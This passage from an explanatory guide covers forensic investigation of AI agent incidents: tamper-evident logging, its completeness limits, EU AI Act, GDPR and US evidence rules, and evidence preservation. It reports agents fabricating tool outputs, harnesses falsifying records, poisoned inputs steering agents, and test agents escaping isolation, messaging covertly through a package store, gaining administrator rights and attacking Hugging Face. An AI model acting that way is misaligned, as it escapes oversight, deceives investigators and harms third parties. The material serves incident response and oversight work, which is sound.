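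An investigator with the bundle, the receipt and a trusted public key can check everything offline. The checking program rejects the bundle if the signature or any hash is wrong. Otherwise it looks for six suspicious patterns, such as an agent fetching a forbidden web address or using an ability it never advertised.

The program flagged all 120 test runs that contained one of the patterns and raised no false alarms on the 120 that didn't. A check typically took under two milliseconds. But Alshammari and colleagues tested only intact bundles, without systematically altering any after signing, so their results show how well the program recognizes suspicious patterns, not whether it detects tampering. The small model that drove the agents also chose the same action in all 20 runs of each kind, so the test is closer to twelve repeated scenarios than to 240 separate trials.

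The tamper detection probably works, because it relies on standard hashes and signatures. The more serious problem is that it doesn't cover events that the capture program missed, false records that agree with one another, or a compromised capture program or signing key. The system also has no trusted outside timestamp. Somebody could substitute an older valid bundle for the right one, unless the investigator has a separate note of which root to expect. The system records traffic between agents, so the invoice company would have to add a record type for generated scripts.

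### A sealed record can still be false

Sealing a record proves that it hasn't changed since it was sealed, but not that it was true when written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with Aider, a coding agent. They gave Aider's harness a hash chain over its own record, then made the harness falsify that record. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

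Records can also be unintentionally incomplete. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects any reply that contains more than one tool call and tells the model to send just one, but the saved record omits both the reply and the rejection. This or a similar omission affected 19 of its 28 runs with one company's model. An investigator asking why the model wrote a particular script would then be missing part of what the model had just read. Agents can also falsify records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports deliberately false tool outputs in more than 7% of the transcripts reviewed from an OpenAI incident.

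Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues made one change in each of 115 records and asked models and people whether anyone had altered them. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85%, but also 42% of the originals. People caught fewer changes than the models did. A majority vote of three people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

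Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a short proof that no check of the log alone can establish that the log is complete. On night 41, for example, the agent may have run a single script, or it may have run a second one that the harness left out of the log. The log would be identical in both cases, with the same valid hashes and signatures, so any check that reads only the log would return the same result.

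This makes claims about an agent easier to refute than to confirm. For example, one database record of the agent deleting a valid invoice refutes the claim "the agent deleted only duplicates". To confirm that claim, the company needs evidence that it recorded every deletion. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident logging system for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

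### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The agent must not be able to write to the log store. This restriction guards against accidents as well as deliberate tampering, because a script that deletes the wrong invoices could just as easily delete log files. The harness can send records to a separate service that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones, and the generated code should have no password for that service.

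The recorder also has to run outside the sandbox, where generated code can't damage it as it could a Python audit hook. Dai and colleagues put their recorder outside the harness as well. It logs all traffic with the model at one point, and the processes started and files changed at another. They blocked every network route except the one through the recorder, and no outside connection succeeded in any of 84 test runs.

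They then compared this second log with the harness's record in both directions. An entry found only in the second log pointed to an omission, and one found only in the harness's record pointed to a fabrication or a change. With the rules fixed before the runs began, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records. In an earlier test, it flagged 37 of 115 untouched records. After the researchers extended the list of permitted differences, partly after seeing those records, it flagged one. A company will probably need to do some tuning for its own harness.

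Recording the model's traffic is not enough if the harness also gives the model false information. In a further experiment, the researchers made a harness change failed test results to passes before the model saw them. The false results entered the model traffic log, but the process log still had the real exit codes, which exposed all 11 cases. Exit codes wouldn't have helped on night 41, because the script ended normally.

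The company therefore needs a second trace of any important action, from the system that the action affected. On night 41 this is the database's log. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that outside services provide such traces as signed receipts. A service that receives a call from an agent signs hashes of the request and the result, encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. Neither the agent nor the company running it can forge the receipt without the service's key. But an action that involves no outside service produces no receipt, a service could collude with the company running the agent, and Figuera concedes that services have no reason yet to issue receipts.

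A trace's independence depends on whom the investigator doubts. The database log is independent of the agent, but the company's administrators control both. If a supplier suspects the company of inventing the whole incident, a bank's record or the model provider's copy of the calls is stronger evidence. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all matched their log exactly.

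A second trace also has to identify the agent. In an invented case from Zhao, an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails to outsiders, while the mail server lists four. The agent might have sent the fourth, but a person could also have sent it from the same account. The invoice agent should therefore have a database account that nobody else uses.

### From requested to corroborated

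AgentDFIR, an open-source tool for investigating coding agents, grades each action by the evidence for it. Suppose the model wrote at the end of night 41 that it had backed up the invoice table and removed the duplicates.

| Level | Meaning | Example from night 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | A person asked for the action | The instruction to remove duplicates |
| Reported | The model wrote that it happened | The closing message about the backup |
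| Observed | The transcript contains a record of the tool call | The call that ran the script |
| Corroborated | Independent evidence confirms it | 4,312 deletions in the database's log, under the agent's account |
| Contradicted | Independent evidence shows that it did not happen | A complete storage log with no backup in it |
| Unknown | There is too little evidence | Whether the script read other tables, if the database logs only changes |

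The label "observed" overstates the strength of the third level, because the transcript still comes from the harness. Two logs written by the same harness don't corroborate each other, however well they agree. Investigators should grade each statement separately, because the database can corroborate the deletions without corroborating the claim that the deleted items were duplicates.

"Contradicted" needs the most care, because a missing entry counts against a claim only if the log would certainly have contained it. Zhao describes an email with no surviving approval, but the approval server's log for that hour is lost, so nobody can tell whether a person approved it. Similarly, if the storage log from night 41 has a ten-minute gap, the backup counts as unknown rather than contradicted.

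## What laws and standards require

How much of this record a company must keep by law depends mainly on what it uses the agent for. The European Union's AI Act, the broadest AI law, applies its logging duties to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety parts of products, covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices.

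Removing duplicate invoices from a company's accounts appears on neither list. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, also clarifies that software used only for automation or efficiency isn't a safety component if it doesn't affect safety. The invoice agent is therefore not high-risk, so the Act's logging duties don't apply to the company.

Annex III would cover the agent if the company used it to score private customers' creditworthiness from their payment history, even with the same harness, the same model and a new script every night. Whether an agent writes its own code does not affect its classification. The amendment mentions agentic AI in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems, but it attaches no logging duty to the term.

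The logging duties have not started, even for high-risk systems. The amendment moved them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems. A system already on the market by then stays exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A new script each night is presumably an output, not a new design. Replacing the hosted model with its successor might well count as a design change, but the amendment does not settle the question.

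### What an Article 12 log would contain

If the company built the agent and uses it to score customers, the company is both the provider, which develops a system or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system.

The text in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to three purposes:

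- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- the provider's monitoring of the system after release
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use

Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those systems must log the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's compliance page, wrongly presents nearly the same list as the minimum for every high-risk system. The appliedAI Institute points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data other systems should record.

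A very thin log might therefore be enough. For night 41, it could record that a run started at 2:00 with a certain model version, that the agent read twelve messages, that a Python script ran and deleted 4,312 rows, and that the run ended without an error. Somebody could use those entries to monitor the agent and notice an unusual night, but couldn't explain it from them.

| Item | Would a log that just satisfies Article 12 contain it? | Reason |
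|---|---|---|
| Generated code | Probably not | Running a script is an event, but Article 12 doesn't ask for the script's text |
| Supplier's email | Probably not | Only biometric systems have to log particular input data |
| Model version | Probably | A change of model could be a substantial modification, which the log must help identify |

A regulator could argue that the log must record more, because it has to make the system traceable to a degree that suits the system's purpose, and an agent's risks lie largely in the scripts it writes. A cautious company should take that argument seriously, but the requirement is worded generally, so a company with a log that records little would have a reasonable defense.

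ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging that was in draft in 2025, describes common logging capabilities and requirements and a model for organizing the logged information. Following an ISO standard is voluntary. Doing so helps a company prove compliance with the EU AI Act only if the EU adopts the standard as a harmonized standard and publishes its reference in the Official Journal. The EU cited late standards as one reason for postponing the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems.

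### How long to keep the logs

Article 19 of the Act requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers.

Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. When an agent uses a hosted model, the model's supplier may hold the sandbox's files and the record of which model answered. Article 25 requires a high-risk system's provider and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The company could use that agreement to secure exact model versions and copies of its calls.

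Companies can lawfully delete logs after six months, but regulators have much longer to act. The EU's AI Office directly supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying model, as well as those built into very large online platforms. It has up to five years after an infringement ends to fine the companies behind these systems, so a company could lawfully delete a log four and a half years before that power expires. The AI Office can order a company to retain data, but the company may already have deleted the log.

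### Who must hear about an incident, and how fast

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, normally to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. For systems the AI Office supervises, providers report to that office instead. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

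artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the deadlines:

- 15 days after the company learns of the incident, in general
- 10 days if somebody died
- 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, meaning unlawful conduct that harms people in several countries

These are outer limits. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or a reasonable likelihood that it did. This is much easier to show than why the agent wrote a particular script. The company would only have to show that the agent probably deleted the invoices, even if it didn't know whether the supplier's email led to the bad rule. It could also file an incomplete report and finish it later.

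The provider must then investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. An engineer who rewrites the agent's instruction and runs the agent again to see whether the fault returns could break this rule, unless they work on a copy.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which covers the reporting of serious incidents, has applied since August 2, 2026, and the amendment to the Act didn't postpone it. As of December 2026, though, there is arguably nothing to report under it, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The article refers to systems "placed on the Union market", so it is not entirely clear whether it covers a system that a company builds only for itself. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission has draft guidance on what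 counts as a serious incident, with a template for the report.

In the United States, California and New York have passed laws requiring the developers of the most powerful models to report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, gives large developers 72 hours to report and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

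The invoice company trains no models of this kind, so neither law binds it. Its model provider probably wouldn't have to report night 41 either. California's definition covers deaths and injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from catastrophic risks, and models that deceive their developers to escape oversight in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. The threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than the missing invoices caused.

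The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is the law most likely to require a report about night 41, because it also covers accidental loss or destruction of personal data. Some of the 4,312 invoices may come from self-employed people and contain their names and bank details. If the company is in the EU, it has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the loss is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Restoring the invoices from a backup the same morning would probably make notification unnecessary, though the company would still have to document the breach. If self-employed suppliers went unpaid for weeks, the company would find it much harder to justify not notifying the authority. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches.

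| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Does it apply to night 41? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15, 10 or 2 days | No, because the agent isn't high-risk |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours, from January 2027 | No |
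| GDPR | The organization responsible for the personal data | 72 hours | Possibly |

Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary for private companies, so it sets no deadlines. NIST's 2025 guide to incident response, SP 800-61 Revision 3, builds on a general cybersecurity framework that recommends collecting incident data and preserving the data's integrity and provenance. That is sound advice for agent transcripts too, but the guide covers computer security in general and doesn't list the records to keep for code that a model writes during a run. In early 2026, NIST asked for public comments on the security of AI agents and began an initiative on standards for them.

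### How data protection law limits the record

The GDPR also restricts what the company can record in the agent's full transcripts and how long it can keep them, because they contain suppliers' names and bank details. The company should collect no more personal data than its purpose requires, and it may keep that data only as long as the purpose requires. The GDPR sets no fixed retention period.

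Where the AI Act and the GDPR conflict, the GDPR takes priority. Article 19 of the AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The 2026 amendment keeps this order of priority, stating that the Act doesn't affect the GDPR apart from special provisions on matters such as correcting bias.

For a high-risk system, the legal duty to keep logs is a valid reason to hold personal data, which makes the conflict less severe. But that reason covers only the data the duty requires. If a minimal log satisfies Article 12, a company can't easily cite Article 12 to justify keeping the full text of every email.

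No statute requires the invoice company to keep logs, so it must justify keeping them by its own interest in finding errors and defending itself against claims. Full transcripts from an unregulated agent can therefore be harder to justify under data protection law than sparse logs from a regulated one. The company can still keep full transcripts, but it should record why it needs them and set a retention period that fits that purpose.

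If a company's accountants reconcile the books every quarter, keeping the text for four months would be easier to defend than keeping it indefinitely. After that, the company could delete the text and keep hashes and basic facts, though even a hash may count as personal data if the company can still link it to a person.

After an incident, the company can suspend deletion for the affected run, and the GDPR allows it to refuse an erasure request when it needs the data for legal claims. It may also have good reason to keep records from some of the forty uneventful nights for comparison. Keeping every transcript from every agent in the company would be much harder to justify.

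### What a court asks of the records

Suppose a supplier sues the company in US federal court over a late payment, and the company blames the misleading email. The company then has to get its records admitted as evidence.

The court first asks whether the records are authentic, meaning they are what the company claims they are. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the company needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that they are. For computer output, Rule 901(b)(9) allows the company to provide this evidence by describing the process that produced the output and showing that the process gives accurate results. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify this in writing instead of testifying. Rule 902(14) allows similar certification for digital copies, typically by comparing hashes.

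Authentic records can still be unreliable. Judge Furman (2026) notes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that a certificate under Rule 902(13) doesn't prevent the other side from objecting that the information is wrong. The distinction matters for agents because their harness can accurately record a false statement. Rule 901(b)(9) blurs the distinction by mentioning accuracy in a rule about authenticity. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses abolishing the rule and a warning that doing so could disrupt the authentication of simple machine-generated evidence. The invoice database's log would be evidence of that kind.

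The court may also want to know the chain of custody, meaning who held the records from the night of the incident onward and what each person did with them. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, lists chain of custody and cross-examination among the existing tools that the council's guidance recommends to judges. A tamper-evident log can reassure a court that nobody changed the records while they were unattended, but only from the time the company sealed them.

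A supplier might respond that the company could have faked the whole transcript with AI. Lee describes an Ontario case, *R. v. Medow*, in which the court accepted that deepfake technology exists but rejected unsupported claims that somebody had manipulated police camera footage. The US committee has drafted a similar rule, Rule 901(c). A party alleging an AI fabrication would first have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The side offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual.

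The committee is holding this draft in reserve because few such disputes have reached the courts. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed had faced one. If courts adopt the rule, they will need to apply it carefully to agents. An AI model did write the script from night 41, so the script is both AI-generated and authentic.

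Another proposal, Rule 707, would cover the reliability of AI output that a party offers without an expert witness, when the same output from a person would count as expert testimony. The party would have to show that the output helps the court, rests on sufficient data and comes from reliable methods, reliably applied. The committee's May 2026 revision would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced the output. Under a draft note, judges would consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

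Rule 707 probably wouldn't cover the script from night 41, because the company is offering it as the program that deleted the invoices, not as an expert opinion that they were duplicates. The usual hearsay objection shouldn't apply to the email either, because the company would use it to show what the model read, not to prove that its contents were true. But if the company asked another model to study the logs and then submitted its conclusion that the email caused the deletions, Rule 707 would apply. AgentSight's automated assessments would raise the same issue.

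Rule 707 is still a draft. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer. After receiving comments, the committee revised the text but declined to send it out for comment again, and put it on the agenda for a meeting with technical experts in the fall of 2026. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving toward shelving the project.

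Rule 702 already requires expert witnesses to use reliable methods, including when they rely on AI. A company that wants to use a model's analysis of its logs in court should therefore have a human investigator check the analysis against the original records and testify about it.

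## Securing the evidence and rebuilding the sequence of events

On the morning after night 41, an accountant reports that thousands of invoices are missing. Nobody knows yet that the agent deleted them, and the agent is due to run again at two the next morning. Before anyone looks for the cause, the company has to prevent further damage and preserve the evidence.

### The first steps

For an agent that runs its own code, a sensible order is:

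1. Stop further harm. The company cancels the next run and takes away the database account's right to delete, after saving a copy of the account's current rights.
2. Freeze the sandbox. An administrator pauses it, so that its programs stop but stay in memory, and turns off any timer that would destroy it.
3. Copy the memory, then the disk. Memory comes first because it disappears when the machine shuts down.
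4. Suspend deletion. The company switches off its own clean-up jobs and asks the model provider in writing to keep its copies of the calls, the sandbox's files and the record of which model answered.
5. Save the prompts and the documents that the agent read, including tool descriptions, notes from earlier nights and the original of every email or web page.

A copy of memory can contain data that is in no file, such as code that a script assembled and ran without saving, or the full input that the harness built for its last model call. Investigators also take an image of the disk, which is a bit-for-bit copy that includes the space where deleted files used to be. They hash both copies and work only on duplicates.

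The order of steps has to change when evidence is about to expire. OpenAI's Code Interpreter discards an idle sandbox after 20 minutes, so one person may need to download its files while another cancels the next run. The request asking the provider to keep its records should list the account, the call IDs and the hours concerned. A provider that has agreed not to store a customer's data will have nothing to keep, so the company should check whether it has such an agreement before an incident.

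The agent's notes from earlier nights are at particular risk, because the next run may overwrite them. The supplier's email is still in the mailbox, but somebody may move or delete it.

On night 41, the harness destroyed the sandbox hours before anyone noticed the data loss, so the second and third steps come too late. The database server, the harness's log, the container image and the previous evening's backup still exist. Many databases leave deleted rows in their files until a clean-up job reuses the space, so an administrator should pause that job before touching anything else on the server.

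Companies sometimes see a warning but don't stop the agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on June 27 had led staff to discover that agents in an earlier test were using Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, to exchange messages and reach other systems. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

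Artifactory failed a week later under the agents' traffic. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws it had found, and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. The next day, agents reached the internet through a different flaw.

### When containment destroys evidence

Stopping an agent can erase its traces. Killing a container ends the programs in it and wipes their memory, and many systems delete the container's files at the same time.

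Restarting an agent can destroy evidence. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw, the personal assistant they studied, deletes log files more than 24 hours old when its logger starts, early in every launch. If an owner learns on Monday that the assistant misbehaved on Saturday and restarts it as a precaution, the restart deletes Saturday's log.

OpenAI's response included careful and destructive steps. When it took Artifactory offline on July 5, it preserved the storage and revoked the agents' credentials. After a new alert on July 19, it had to move faster because agents had by then gained administrator rights over part of its infrastructure. OpenAI reports that in the first hours of July 20, responders shut down six groups of containers that models had created, disabled 311 package repositories that the agents used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also reimaged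 the compromised machines (overwrote their disks with a clean system) and began rebuilding the storage and a database.

Reimaging a machine destroys any data on it that nobody has copied. OpenAI's account of the response mentions preserving files that the agents had left in an account at another company, but it doesn't mention copying the machines before reimaging them. The preserved files soon provided the clue that linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face. If responders had deleted the files to close off the account, the link would have taken longer to find.

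Delay can also make evidence less reliable. OpenAI copied the agents' messages on July 20, a day after agents had gained control of the system that stored those messages. Greenblatt, who later studied the messages, thought it unlikely that agents had altered them much but couldn't rule it out.

Pausing the sandbox can often stop the harm and keep the evidence. Some hosted services don't offer a pause, though, and a paused script may keep database records locked so that nobody else can use them. Cutting off the network is the next best option, although a program that loses its connection may crash or delete its temporary files.

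If a script is deleting invoices and nothing else will stop it, the company should kill it and accept the loss of evidence. A good harness record outside the sandbox will still contain the script. But after a run has ended, responders have no reason to wipe anything before copying it.

### What OpenClaw leaves on a disk

To copy the right things, investigators need to know where a particular agent keeps its traces. Gruber and Hilgert worked this out for OpenClaw by experiment. They installed it on a virtual machine and saved an image of the disk. Then they carried out one action at a time, such as setting up the agent or sending it a request, and saved a new image after each.

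Comparing the images from before and after an action reveals the traces it left. The researchers' software listed every file that had appeared, disappeared, or changed in name, contents or timestamps. A filter removed changes that the operating system makes on its own. The researchers then opened the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had typed.

Nearly all the traces specific to OpenClaw were in one hidden folder in the user's home directory. The session transcripts there contain the most evidence. They record the user's messages, the model's replies, changes of model, and each tool call with its result. A call and its result share an ID, so an investigator can pair them. The result of a shell command may also include its exit code and running time. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript, so investigators can still read it.

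Separate daily logs repeat some of these events. If a tool call appears in a log but not in the transcript, somebody may have edited the transcript. OpenClaw also lists the tasks that the main agent handed to helper agents, but it keeps each entry only briefly. Depending on the settings, it removes an entry as soon as the task ends or about an hour after the task began.

Gruber and Hilgert sort the evidence into five groups, which also work as a checklist for the invoice agent.

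| Group | Main sources in OpenClaw | Equivalent for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Session transcripts, as far as the provider returns the model's reasoning | Raw model outputs |
| Identity and configuration | Settings file and its backups, standing instructions | Harness settings, tool definitions, database rights |
| Knowledge | Memory notes, user profile, search index | Notes from earlier nights |
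| Communication | Session transcripts, received attachments | The nightly instruction and the suppliers' emails |
| Actions and effects | Tool calls in the transcripts, records of scheduled jobs | Scripts and the database's log |

The researchers checked the five groups against published studies of two other programs, and every AI-related trace in those studies fit one of the groups. This is modest support, because the groups are broad and the researchers didn't examine either program themselves.

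OpenClaw keeps old copies of its settings file, so an investigator can use the last copy saved before the incident as the best approximation of the settings at the time. It doesn't keep old copies of memory notes. But if the agent read or edited a note during a session, the transcript contains the text, and an investigator can reconstruct earlier versions from several sessions. Changes the owner made directly in the file will be missing.

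Gruber and Hilgert found that the same request to OpenClaw didn't always leave the same traces, even when they fixed every condition they could control. When asked for a reminder, OpenClaw might create a scheduled job or add the reminder to a file of tasks that it checks periodically. They attribute the variation to chance in the model's output, notes and files in the input that change between runs, and outside services that can give different answers. Ordinary software created the settings, credentials and folder layout, which were the same each time.

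A missing trace is weak evidence that an agent didn't do something. An investigator who finds no scheduled job can't conclude that nobody set a reminder. The invoice agent might export the table to a file before deleting rows one night and delete them directly the next, so the lack of an export file doesn't rule out a deletion.

The details will soon be out of date, because the experiments covered one version of a fast-changing program on one operating system. The experiments also left out memory and network traffic.

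### Working backward from the damage

A pile of traces doesn't show how one event led to another. A provenance graph links processes, files, messages and network connections according to which affected which. Samuel King and Peter Chen built an early tool of this kind, BackTracker, in 2003 to find out how intruders had broken into a computer. Cai and colleagues describe the essence of its method as the analysis of dependencies. It starts from the damage and works toward the entry point:

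1. Put the damaged object in the graph, with the time of the damage as its limit.
2. Read the log backward. If an event shows that something affected an object in the graph before that object's limit, add it and draw an arrow.
3. Give the new object the time of that event as its own limit, and continue.

For night 41, the investigator starts with the invoice table at 2:09:46, when the deletion took effect. The database log links the deletion to a connection from the agent's account, which came from a Python process in the sandbox. The harness started that process at 2:09:41, so the investigator adds the harness to the graph, along with any inputs it received before then. These include the supplier's email, which the harness fetched at 2:03:12, but not a settings file it read at 2:10:20, when the script was already running.

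The graph shows everything that could have influenced the script, which is usually much more than what actually influenced it. The harness fetched twelve messages that night, and the graph includes all twelve. If the harness is a single process that has run since the first night, a log that records only processes and files connects the script to every message from all 41 nights, or 492 messages at twelve a night.

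Cai and colleagues explain that later researchers reduced this problem by splitting long-running processes into smaller units of work, or by adding the application's own logs to those of the operating system. The run and step IDs in the harness's record similarly reduce the problem for an agent, cutting the 492 messages to twelve. But the IDs can't show which of the twelve affected the script, because all of them went into the model's input together.

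### From a step in the log to a line of code

Cai and colleagues built Origin, a tool that applies backward tracing to an application's source code. In their GPT-Researcher example, a user complained that a research summary contained false information. The analyst concluded from the log that the information came from a poisoned document in the application's own collection, rather than from a model hallucination or a manipulated web page. That conclusion seems hasty, since the log listed links to web pages but not their contents. Inspecting the remaining 1,518 function calls by hand would still have taken hours.

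Origin builds a graph with two layers. The lower layer follows data through the program's variables, starting from the result of every outside call. The upper layer groups functions by their role in the agent, such as reading outside material, recalling stored documents, assembling the model's input, or planning and acting. Developers label a small share of the functions (2% to 9% in the five applications tested), and rules extend the labels to the rest.

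The analyst can then ask a question in terms of the agent's jobs. For the poisoned document, the analyst asked whether text from stored documents flowed into the model's input and from there into an action. This reduced the lower layer from 7,284 points to 2,213. The analyst looked through those, picked a likely starting point and end point, and searched for the paths between them. One of the paths found began at the call that loaded the document.

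Across the eight incidents, the first kind of question cut the graph to between 6% and 36% of its original size, and each investigation ended with a single candidate. These results probably overstate somewhat how well the tool works, because Cai and colleagues added one of their nine sorting rules after seeing that the case studies needed it, and then tested the tool on the same incidents.

The one exception to the restriction to fixed workflows is SWE-agent, whose model repeatedly chooses which tool to use next. Origin still found the call that had fetched a malicious bug report, because the program fetched the report before the model's loop began and the harmful effect came after the loop ended.

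That shortcut doesn't work for the invoice agent, because the agent both reads the email and carries out the deletion inside the loop. In the harness's source code, every tool's result flows into the model's input, and every script comes from the model's output. A graph of that code would therefore connect everything the agent can read with everything it can do. The investigator needs the records of the particular run to narrow down those connections.

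### The timeline of night 41

Those records come from computers whose clocks may not be synchronized. In the invoice company's raw logs, the script ends at 2:09:47 and the deletion takes effect at 2:10:26. If these times are correct, the invoices disappeared 39 seconds after the script finished, which would point to a background process or another user.

The explanation is that the database server's clock was ahead. At the start of each run, the harness sends the database a short test query, and both sides log it. On night 41, the harness logged the query at 2:00:05 and the database logged it at 2:00:45. The database's clock was therefore about 40 seconds ahead, so the investigator subtracts 40 seconds from the times in the database's log. This correction could be off by the time the query took to arrive, which is normally a fraction of a second within one company's network.

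| Corrected time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 16:42:10, the day before | The supplier's email arrives | Mail server |
| 02:00:00 | The harness starts a run in a clean sandbox | Harness |
| 02:03:12 | The mail tool returns twelve messages, including the supplier's | Harness |
| 02:05:30 | The agent reads sample invoices, some marked "pending" | Harness |
| 02:09:40 | The model returns a script that deletes "pending" invoices | Harness |
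| 02:09:41 | Python starts the script | Harness |
| 02:09:43 | The agent's account connects to the database | Database, recorded as 02:10:23 |
| 02:09:46 | The deletion of 4,312 invoices takes effect | Database, recorded as 02:10:26 |
| 02:09:47 | The script ends with exit status 0 | Harness |
| 02:11:00 | The harness destroys the sandbox | Harness |
| 08:40:00 | An accountant reports the missing invoices | Help desk |

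The investigator keeps the original times next to the corrected ones so that someone else can check the corrections. The timeline should also include the responders' actions, because a later reader might otherwise mistake an administrator's change to an account's permissions for part of the incident.

The timeline shows that the email reached the model before the model wrote the script, so the email could have caused the bad rule. So could the sample invoices, which also arrived before the script was written and contained the same word. The investigator can rule out anything that arrived after 2:09:40, but needs to run experiments on the run itself to choose between the email and the invoices.

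### How two inquiries became one

The July attack on Hugging Face required the same kind of reconstruction on a far larger scale. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. When OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19, nothing suggested a connection to the break-in.

On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from the agents' account at the other company. They told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because its own investigators knew an attacker had taken them. Hugging Face also reported that its investigators had found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account.

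The matching credentials alone suggested what OpenAI calls a possible link, since two intruders can steal the same password. The server name was much stronger evidence because an unrelated attacker would have little reason to use OpenAI's internal package store. Neither company could have made the connection from its own records.

OpenAI then let outsiders examine the agents' behavior. Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, worked with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits and ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board.

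The board alone took a lot of work to read because agents had written messages into Artifactory folder names and split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to fit. Its roughly 1.2 million entries contained a little over 70,000 messages and files. Individual messages were often too cryptic to understand on their own, so the investigators traced them to the agents that had written and read them and used the surrounding transcript to work out what they meant. About 1,200 agents had used the board. An AI model searched the transcripts for attacks on Hugging Face and identified about 700 agents that had taken part.

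### Testing whether the records were complete

The investigators' first collection of transcripts was badly incomplete. OpenAI had assembled about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test the collection, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript each one came from. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators found the transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI searched harder and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the collection held roughly 30% of the activity.

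OpenAI next supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first collection. It found these with a simpler search for any agent in the test that had accessed the message board during the period. The investigators again drew 100 random messages. This time they traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and six more to a particular agent, but could not trace the remaining one.

Greenblatt concludes that the agents in the collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. With one miss in 100, the true figure could plausibly be from about 94.5% to nearly 100%, so the conclusion is reasonable but slightly too strong. The transcripts contained a little over 90% of the activity because many had gaps. When a container reset to an earlier state, the transcript lost the most recent steps, but the messages the agent had already posted stayed on the board.

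This test works because agents wrote the messages in one place and OpenAI recorded the transcripts in another. It can't reveal agents that did harm without posting anything. The invoice company could run a similar check by picking 100 random deletions from the database's log for the 41 nights and looking for the run that made each one. If seven had no matching run, either the harness's record would be incomplete or somebody else would be using the agent's account.

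### Rebuilding missing times

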